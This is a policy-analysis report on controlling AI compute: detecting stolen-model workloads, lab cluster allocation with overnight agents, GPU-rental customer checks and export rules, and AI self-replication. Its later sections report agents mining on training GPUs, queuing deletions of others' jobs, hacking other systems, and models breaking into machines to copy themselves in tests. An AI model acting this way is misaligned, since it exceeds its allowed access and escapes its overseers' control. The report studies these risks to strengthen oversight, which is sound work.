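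An alarm for stolen models is likely to produce many more false alerts than an alarm for mining. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers who rent GPUs, and thieves control ten of the accounts. If the thieves are mining, an alarm for connections to mining addresses might catch nine of them and wrongly flag one honest customer, so nine of its ten alerts would be correct. If the thieves are running stolen models, the provider might instead look for unusually heavy and steady GPU use. Even if that alarm also caught nine thieves and flagged only 2% of honest customers, it would produce about 200 false alerts, and an investigator would have to examine about 23 customers for each thief found. In practice the alarm would probably do worse, because many customers rent GPUs for heavy, steady use.

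A stolen cloud account is more likely to provide enough hardware for mining than for running a leading AI model. A miner can earn something on almost any processor, so nearly every stolen account is worth using. In the campaign against AWS customers, the intruder mined on ordinary servers as well as GPU servers, and the GPU types AWS listed were all older than the H100. A leading model may need a few dozen advanced accelerators. Because the default GPU quota is 0, the key to an ordinary company's AWS account often wouldn't be enough to run such a model. The failed attempts to start a P5 server in November 2025 suggest that even an intruder with administrator powers can have trouble getting advanced chips.

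Smaller models need much less, and the lesser server that the same intruder did obtain could run many of them. Thieves can also look beyond the largest providers. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* reports "security horror stories" from tests of neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, so scarce chips are not necessarily well guarded.

Mining also tolerates interruption. The campaign's GPU servers were spot servers, which AWS can take back, but a miner loses very little work when that happens. A small model on a single server could tolerate interruption almost as well, because the thief could reload the weights elsewhere and would lose only the tasks in progress. A large model spread over four servers would stop whenever AWS took one back, so it would need more dependable capacity, which is harder to get without a quota or a reservation.

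Misuse is even harder to detect when the user pays for the servers, because no key has been stolen and no victim will complain about a bill. The providers questioned Parks about his unpaid balances as well as his usage. They would have had little reason to question a customer who paid on time and used GPUs for what looked like normal AI work.

An unauthorized model is hardest to spot in an organization that already runs many authorized ones. ROME's mining stood out because legitimate jobs on a training cluster don't produce mining traffic. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second copy of a model, and the copy had made no outside connections, the firewall would not have flagged it. The team could still have found it by checking that every busy GPU was running a job that a named person had requested. This check works without identifying what a program is doing, but it requires a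 complete record of the jobs the GPUs are supposed to be running.

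## Allocating a laboratory's cluster when AI agents run experiments

AI agents now write and launch experiments too, which makes it harder for an AI company to match every busy GPU to a job that a named person requested. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still make the largest decisions, such as when to train the next model. It is much less clear who decides how much computing power an agent may use on an ordinary night.

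### From leadership to a single job

An AI company uses its accelerators to train new models, run finished models for customers (serving), and do research, which includes many small experiments. Leaders set each use's share, teams receive budgets, and researchers submit jobs that count against those budgets. A scheduler then ranks and places the jobs, as at any other company.

In a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ranked about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months. The ranking guided how OpenAI allocated computing power among some 500 researchers. Chen said the hardest decisions involved the projects OpenAI couldn't fund, and that people were "very creative" in making backroom deals for GPUs. Exploratory research received more computing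 power than training the final models did.

By June 2026 OpenAI was concentrating its resources more. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said each research organization had perhaps three to five main bets, which received large blocks of computing power. Managers could adjust these blocks somewhat and also had flexible pools to allocate as they liked, so a small project could get GPUs without anyone at the top having ranked it.

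The computing power a company announces for a team may differ from what the team receives. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this share, only a much smaller amount through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. An auditor should compare any stated allocation with the cluster's usage records.

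### When the researcher goes home

A researcher working without agents has to write the code, submit the job, look at the results and decide what to try next, so a team's working hours limit how quickly it can spend its budget. An agent can do all of this overnight and start another experiment as soon as the last one ends.

An AI agent that runs experiments can save computing power by stopping a failing run overnight. It can also waste a lot. If it kept restarting a crashing eight-GPU job throughout a 60-hour weekend, it would use 480 GPU-hours and produce nothing.

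Making researchers faster speeds up AI development by a smaller factor, because experiments still need accelerators. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, guesses that research and development as a whole would double in speed once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If that is roughly right, agents make computing power the tighter constraint, and decisions about who gets it matter more.

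Agents can also fix failing jobs on the cluster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It did in about two hours what would normally have been two to three days of work.

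### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason, given in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, is that AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises the AI-written share without adding much useful output.

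The share of code that agents write is also weak evidence of how much they use the cluster. An agent could write all the code for an experiment and leave a person to launch it, or it could launch a thousand copies of an experiment that a person wrote. The number of jobs that agents launch and the GPU-hours those jobs use would be better evidence.

The clearest published example is a safety research project from April 2026, in which agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed ideas and designed every experiment. In 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the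 best the stronger model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

The project used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 for each hour an agent worked. Anthropic doesn't say who approved the total or whether the agents had to stop at a limit. Clear public statements on who approves an agent's computing power are hard to find.

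Across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Nuro's overnight agents study errors in the company's driving software, run experiments and keep revising their approach. They need a clear score to optimize because nobody is awake to judge the results.

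OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers often run several coding agents at once, and that the company is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That includes deciding whether to turn a promising experiment into a large one, but it does not rule out agents launching the small experiments that come first.

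### The queued deletions

An agent can damage other work on a cluster. At Anthropic, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs, but auto mode's classifier stopped the deletions.

Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for, who owned the jobs or when the jobs had last saved their progress. The damage depends largely on the time since the last save. If the deletions had stopped jobs on 400 GPUs five hours after their last save, the company would have lost 2,000 GPU-hours, worth about $10,400 at the summer 2026 rental price. Jobs that save every half hour would have lost at most a tenth of that, plus the time needed to restart.

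Requiring approval for new jobs would not have prevented this, because the training jobs were already running. A computing budget would not have helped either, since deleting a job uses almost no GPU time. An agent with a budget of zero could still destroy a week of someone else's work if its permissions allowed it.

The cluster therefore needs a separate limit on what agents can stop. The simplest rule is that an agent may delete only jobs it started. An agent could still diagnose a problem such as the debugging option under that rule, as long as it could read other people's jobs and test changes on copies. A company could also limit how many jobs one agent can stop in an hour, and hold larger deletions until the jobs' owners agree. The classifier would then be a backup to these limits.

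### Approving 24,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a research team wants 500 agents to test ideas overnight, with eight GPUs each for six hours. The total is

500 × 8 × 6 = 24,000 GPU-hours,

on 4,000 GPUs at once. At the rental price used earlier, that would cost about $125,000, or $41.53 for each hour an agent works. This is almost twice the hourly cost of Anthropic's nine-agent project, so the example is on the expensive side but not absurd.

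If each experiment takes half an hour, every agent runs 12 of them, and the team launches 6,000 jobs in the night. The company could ask a person to approve each job or to approve the whole budget once:

| | Approval per job | Approval per budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 6,000 | 1 |
| Review time | 200 hours, at two minutes each | Perhaps an hour |
| What the reviewer can judge | One experiment's code and purpose | The goal, the total cost and the limits |
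| Computing time lost while waiting | 8,000 GPU-hours, if each approval takes ten minutes and the GPUs stay reserved | None once the work begins |
| What can go wrong | Reviewers stop reading | Agents spend the budget on something else |

Approving every job would keep about 33 people busy all night, and people who approve agents' requests at that rate catch few of the bad ones. GPUs left idle while jobs waited for approval would also cost about $41,500, unless the scheduler ran other jobs on them. Someone who approves a budget instead has time to ask what the experiments are for and whether the results are worth $125,000.

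However, a limit on the total alone is loose, because the same 24,000 GPU-hours would let a single agent take all 4,000 GPUs for six hours and train one much larger model. The approval should therefore also limit each job and each agent, for example to eight GPUs per job and 48 GPU-hours per agent. The jobs should run at a priority too low to evict anyone else's, and restarts should count against the same budget.

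The team could also release the budget in parts. With all 500 agents working, the first 2,400 GPU-hours would last 36 minutes, just long enough for each agent to finish one experiment. A person could read a summary of those results before releasing the rest. If half the agents were testing the same idea, or had found a way to raise the score without solving the problem, the team would find out after spending about $12,500.

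The person who approved the compute may also be more removed from the agents' work than the team thinks. Suppose the team is allocated 5,000 GPUs for a month, or 3.6 million GPU-hours over 30 days. One night of agent runs uses 0.7% of that, so whoever agreed to the monthly allocation has already approved enough compute for 150 such nights. Unless the company requires a separate decision for large agent runs, nobody has to approve that night's use.

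Budgets also make it easier to trace what is running. If every job is labeled with a budget and every budget has a human owner, software can match each busy GPU to a person, even when an agent wrote and launched the job. That person is responsible for the spending but may not know about the experiment. This matching would not have exposed Alibaba's ROME agent, which misused GPUs already assigned to its own training.

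### Pauses and waiting periods

A company's leaders can stop far more computing than any job reviewer can, and in 2026 they did so several times. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a government security test.

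Afterwards OpenAI introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. If nobody can resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. A job therefore stops if everyone ignores the alert, instead of running until someone intervenes. The tools help only with activity they detect, and an outside review in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The company has since widened that monitoring.

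Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident to prompt the delay. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to steer safely, although he considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work.

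During a delay like this, a cluster may do other work rather than sit idle. If the run would have used 10,000 GPUs, a six-week delay frees about 10 million GPU-hours, enough for 420 nights of the 500-agent example. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and be using the time to train them further. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. An outside check of what the GPUs were running would settle the question better than either guess.

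Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The wait restricts which model may do the research but doesn't limit the amount of computing power. During those 14 days, 500 agents running on last month's model could still use the same 4,000 GPUs. Enforcing the rule on a cluster would require identifying the model behind each agent, which separate machine identities could show. It would also require identifying the purpose of each job, which is harder because a faster way to train small models, for example, could both help safety researchers and speed up the next frontier model.

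Forecasters disagree about how much these measures achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The ranges around these medians are very wide.

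Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days if six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control of its AI. He thinks the company should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland's group is more positive about waiting periods but wants longer ones, and also favors capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would limit how much computing power leaders can hand out, so it would reduce the agents' total budget whichever model they ran on.

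### Does scarcity keep the decision human?

There are never enough accelerators, which is one reason to expect people to keep control of allocation. OpenAI's president said in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that the world will not have enough computing power to meet everyone's demand for AI. Giving a GPU to one project therefore means taking it from another. Researchers who lose out will want to argue their case to a person, and leaders will want to make the choices that the company's future depends on. Chen's stories of refusals and backroom deals fit this view.

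But agents will also generate many more ideas that need a decision. If Chen and Pachocki spent ten minutes on each of 300 projects, a review would take 50 hours. With 3,000 proposals it would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, and the review happens every month or two. They would have to work from a shortlist. If an agent wrote the shortlist, it would reject most of the proposals, and Chen and Pachocki might never see them.

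There is some evidence that agents could become good at allocating compute. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had steered a session in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had room to improve, the result does not show that Claude has better judgment in general. Picking the next step in one investigation is also much easier than dividing a cluster between teams. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

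Scarcity is a good reason to expect leaders to keep dividing the cluster between a few large bets, but it gives little reason to expect them to choose individual experiments. When GPUs are scarce, ranking experiments well and quickly is more valuable, so a company has more reason to use an agent's recommendations if they prove accurate.

A company can test whether its leaders still decide how the cluster is allocated. Before each review, the leaders could rank a random sample of proposals, including some the agent rejected, without seeing the agent's ranking. The company would then compare both rankings with the final allocation. If the allocation nearly always follows the agent's order, even where the leaders first ranked the proposals differently, the agent is in effect allocating the cluster. That might still be a good arrangement if its choices lead to better research, but the company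 should then audit the agent's ranking as closely as it once questioned its managers.

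## Verifying who is buying large amounts of computing power

A laboratory can match each busy GPU to an employee, but a cloud provider rents GPUs to strangers and usually cannot tell from the hardware whether they are doing legitimate work or running a stolen model. It can instead check who the customers are, who owns them, who is paying, what they say the computing power is for, and how much of it they use.

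The US government has tried three times since 2021 to regulate checks on who is buying large amounts of computing power. All three attempts focus on foreign customers, increasingly Chinese companies, rather than on AI systems that obtain computing power for themselves.

### The 2024 proposal on customer identity

The first attempt to verify these buyers began with an executive order in January 2021. Three years later, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or kept an account. Providers and their resellers would also have to certify each year that they were complying (Akin, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024).

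If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its "beneficial owners". According to the National Law Review, these included anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would qualify by ownership, and the provider would have to determine whether any of them had substantial control.

Under the proposal, providers would also have to report any deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives the example of a foreign corporation that signs an agreement to train such a model on a US provider's machines. Commerce left the technical definition of these models for later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges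 of Artificial Intelligence* warned that, without narrow limits, the definition could cover any sufficiently large model.

Providers would have to report only deals they knew about. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer if a provider deliberately avoided finding out.

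The proposal never took effect. Public comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the legal basis for the reporting duty.

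### The Remote Access Security Act

Under US export rules, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the controls therefore did not stop data centers from renting computing power to customers in countries where the chips themselves would need an export license.

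The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to such chips the way it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026. The Senate sent it to its banking committee and does not appear to have voted on it since.

In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on selling some chips to China by moving those sales to case-by-case decisions. For a while, this easing coincided with a House effort to stop Chinese companies from renting other chips.

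### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

BIS eventually acted without the bill, citing its existing powers under a 2018 law. It released a new rule on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. The rule is "interim final", meaning it applies while the public is still commenting on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

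The rule regulates the rental of computing power indirectly, by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will supply more than 12 million units of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

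Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, divides the checking between several parties:

- Chip exporters check the data centers they supply.
- Data centers check their customers, including anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
- Foreign chip factories check the designers whose chips they make.
- BIS decides each license application case by case.

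If a data center starts supplying a Chinese company with more computing power than the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license then, even if the original chip sale did not require one. Data centers that were already doing this on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this license if they file the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

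The rule may leave a gap inside the United States. It covers data centers "wherever located", but only when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents GPUs that are already installed in Virginia, no chip has to leave the country. The House bill would let Commerce control that access directly, and the 2024 proposal would at least have made the provider identify the customer.

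### How many GPUs the threshold allows

The unit in the rule is total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's rating is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

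12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. At the summer 2026 price, they would cost about $95,000 a day.

| Amount of computing power | H100s | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The company's eight-GPU server | 8 | 1% |
| Four servers, perhaps enough for one copy of a leading model | 32 | 4% |
| The threshold | 760 | 100% |
| The most that one organization can reserve through AWS Capacity Blocks for a given date | 2,048 | 270% |
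| The 500 agents that run experiments overnight | 4,000 | 530% |

So AWS's self-service reservations can exceed the threshold several times over. A provider that relied on its sales staff to notice very large foreign customers could miss one who ordered this way.

Because the threshold is based on performance, it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000, so about 333 of them, or 42 servers, would reach it.

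BIS also counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. Each site supplies about 6.3 million units, below the threshold. If the sites are linked, they supply about 12.6 million together, and the rental needs a license.

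A customer could rent 400 GPUs from each of two unrelated providers, and the definition of linked data centers would not count them together. An employee could likewise avoid the rule on jobs over 16 GPUs by splitting an order. It is also unclear whether a provider has to add up the computing power of different Chinese customers. The rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". The law firm suggests that the industry comment on the threshold and on how to add sites together.

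### What software checks and what a person decides

Much of this checking is already routine for software, because banks have long had to identify their customers too.

| Check | What software can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Read a passport or company registration and compare it with other records | Whether to accept a document that the software cannot confirm |
| Ownership | Search company registers and trace the chain of owners | Who really controls the customer when the registers give no answer |
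| Payment | Confirm the account and compare its holder's name with the customer's | Whether there is an innocent reason for someone else to pay |
| Stated use | Compare the customer's description with how it uses the servers | Whether the description is believable |
| Size | Add up the customer's GPUs and refuse an order that would cross the threshold | Which accounts belong to the same customer |

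Software can compare customers' names with government lists of restricted companies and people. Many names are similar, so a person normally has to check the uncertain matches. If software flagged 200 of a provider's 10,000 customers, checking them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

The size check is the easiest to automate. If an unlicensed Chinese customer had a scaling rule that allowed up to 200 eight-GPU H100 servers, the 95th server would put the customer over the threshold. The provider could set the customer's quota at 94, and software would then refuse to launch another, even if no one was watching. But the quota would work only if the provider already knew that the customer was Chinese and had no other accounts.

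Ownership is harder to verify. US officials suspect one company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Stan describes it as a Singapore company, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it Chinese. A data center operator would have to settle which it is to know whether the November rule applied to such a customer. A company register might show only where the customer was incorporated, but the rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

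Checks on stated use are the least reliable. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the ones online shops use to suggest products. A customer who wanted to train a language model could claim to be building a recommender system. Charles Parks told a cloud provider a similar story when he said his servers were for 10,000 students. To test the claim, a data center operator would have to look at how the customer uses the machines, which raises the earlier problem of recognizing workloads.

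License review is the clearest point at which a person can still refuse. A BIS official can ask questions that a form does not cover, and the data center cannot legally go ahead without an answer. But one license could cover thousands of server launches, and the review would be a formality if BIS approved almost every application.

### The cost of checking, and of losing customers

Businesses objected to the 2024 proposal mainly because of cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks expensive, especially for small companies, and ineffective against large-scale abuse, and preferred better security practices. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off US clouds but also expected the checks to be ineffective.

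The objection is much stronger for small orders than for large ones. If a thorough customer review takes 40 hours and costs $6,000, it costs six times as much as renting the company's eight-GPU server for a day, but only about 6% as much as renting 760 H100s for a day. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks, though not necessarily this thorough, for foreign customers of any size. The November rule avoids most of this cost by starting at 12 million units.

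Lost business could cost far more. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of that loss is intended, because the rule aims to stop certain rentals. The loss becomes a problem if legitimate customers also leave, or if Chinese companies move to providers that do not use American chips.

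In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked Commerce to let providers rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. This would be easy for providers, but a dishonest customer could sign a false certification. That would at least give prosecutors a false statement to use later. Parks went to prison for fraud, although too late to prevent the providers' losses. A shell company with no assets or staff within reach of a US court has much less to fear from prosecution.

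### Privacy

Customer checks require providers to collect passports, bank details and lists of owners, which thieves can steal. Even a rule that covers only foreigners affects everyone, because a provider has to find out which customers are foreign.

A high threshold reduces this problem, since few people rent 760 GPUs. A provider could also have a specialist company check the documents and pass on only the result, although the specialist would then become a target for attackers. Customer checks are less intrusive than watching workloads in one important way, because a provider can learn who rents its machines without seeing their data or models.

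### Resellers and shell companies

A data center that rents GPUs to a reseller may never deal with the people who use them. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller needs to know whether a Chinese company gets access to more than about 760 of them. Its contract could give it the right to inspect the reseller's customer records, but the reliability of those records depends on how well the reseller checks its customers.

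Shell companies can hide the customer entirely. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the power use given earlier for an H100 cluster, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, more than 1,500 times the threshold. If the estimate is roughly right, earlier checks on who was buying chips failed on a very large scale.

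Renting through a shell company may be riskier than smuggling chips, since the rented chips stay in a data center where somebody can inspect or disconnect them. The customer also has to keep paying, at about $95,000 a day for 760 H100s, which leaves a record. BIS is also trying to make governments share responsibility. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or stricter export rules.

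Chip makers can add their own checks, though these may be looser than the law. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota". If the quota counts GPUs, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the amount that now requires a license.

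### What could carry over to AI systems

Parts of the November rule could help control AI systems that obtain computing power for themselves. It requires data centers to keep checking after the first sale, count linked sites together, and identify who is in control behind the account holder. A rule for AI systems could use the same methods to require that every large account have a verified person or company responsible for it, wherever they are based.

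To cover a copy of a leading model running on 32 H100s, the threshold would have to fall from 12 million units to about 500,000, which would bring in many more ordinary customers. The $6,000 review would then cost about as much as the smallest of them pay for a day and a half's rent, so providers would probably leave most of the checking to software.

Even then, the checks would catch an AI system only if it needed its own account and could not pass the identity check. An agent using its owner's account, or a thief using a stolen key, would appear to be a customer the provider had already approved.

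## Judging what these checks can stop when AI systems are copied

The owner's software can start a new copy of an AI model as demand rises, a person can start one with or without permission, or an AI system can start one itself. In all three cases, software usually handles the request for one more copy without human approval. Quotas, prices and the owners of hardware can still limit how many copies of a large model run. They limit small models much less, because a small model may need only one GPU.

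### The gates on each route

| | The owner's software adds a copy | A person starts one | An AI system starts one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The owner has them | Downloads published weights, or steals private ones | Copies published weights, or its own if it can reach them |
| Credentials | A role that an administrator set up | The person's own account, or a stolen key | Permissions it already has, or a stolen key |
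| Identity check | Once, when the owner opened the account | Only for a new account | Only for a new account |
| Quota and free hardware | Software checks both | Software checks both | Software checks both, unless the AI takes over a running server |
| Payment | The owner | The person, or a victim | Its owner, a victim, or money it has obtained |
| People who could refuse | Whoever approved the scaling rule | Sometimes a colleague or the provider's staff | Often nobody |

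Suppose the company with eight GPUs now uses its model to answer customers' questions, and an engineer has approved a scaling rule that allows up to ten copies. When demand rises, software starts a fourth copy, and nobody at either company looks at the request.

An employee who wants to start a copy by hand may need a colleague to review the request, but a thief with a stolen key can skip that review by sending the request straight to the provider, as cryptocurrency miners do with stolen keys. A thief who opens a new account has to pay, may have to pass an identity check, and often starts with a GPU quota of zero.

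An AI system faces the fewest checks when its owner has already given it a cluster to work on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, cites an experiment in which models had access to a Kubernetes cluster and came under operational pressure. More than half of them tried to copy themselves. This may be less sinister than it sounds, because scaling software also adds copies under pressure, but an agent with those permissions can copy itself without anyone's approval. Outside its owner's systems, an AI system has to either rent a server, which means passing an identity check and paying the bill, or break into one, which avoids both.

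### How much hardware one copy needs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. Their size is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

where a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 122 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up about 122 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs two of them.

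| Parameters | Bits each | Weights | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 1 | $5.19 |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | 2 | $10.38 |
| 122 billion | 16 | 244 GB | 4 | $20.76 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 16 | $83.06 |

The costs use AWS's summer 2026 price for an eight-GPU server, divided by eight. Air and colleagues give prices from cheaper providers: $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, and $1 to $2 for a single A100, an older chip that can run the 27-billion-parameter model. Thirteen H100s have just enough memory to hold the trillion-parameter model, but a model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the table assumes two full servers.

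Counting servers understates how many copies of a model could run. The company's eight-GPU server could hold four copies of the 122-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, so a manager who approves one server approves room for four copies. At two GPUs per copy, a customer just under the US threshold of about 760 H100s could run almost 380. Each copy can also work on many requests at once, so there could be many more agents at work than copies.

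Some agents can replicate without having their own model weights. According to *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, OpenClaw and similar agents consist of small text files, totaling around 50 kilobytes, and call a model run by someone else. A copy of such an agent needs only an ordinary computer and access to the model. GPU quotas for renters would not affect it, but the company that serves the model could cut off its access.

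### What models have managed in tests

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, an early set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues. It measured the separate skills a model would need to copy itself, such as getting money, renting servers and stealing weights. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

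Scores on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose quickly, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI warns that the evaluations are simplified versions of real tasks, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Its blog listed no newer replication score by late October 2026.

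Another benchmark, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), did not test whether models could buy hardware. Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts at its five tasks, but one task only required the agent to copy its own code into its working folder.

Researchers at Fudan University tested the whole process of copying. According to Air and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts. The researchers had given it direct access to the second machine, so it didn't have to rent and pay for a server or break into one.

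In Palisade's experiments, the models also had to break into other machines to make copies. The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced a working copy in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025. Counting refusals as failures lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 to 72%. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts, also excluding refusals, and in one run spread through machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

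These targets were much easier than real ones. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. Every target also had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

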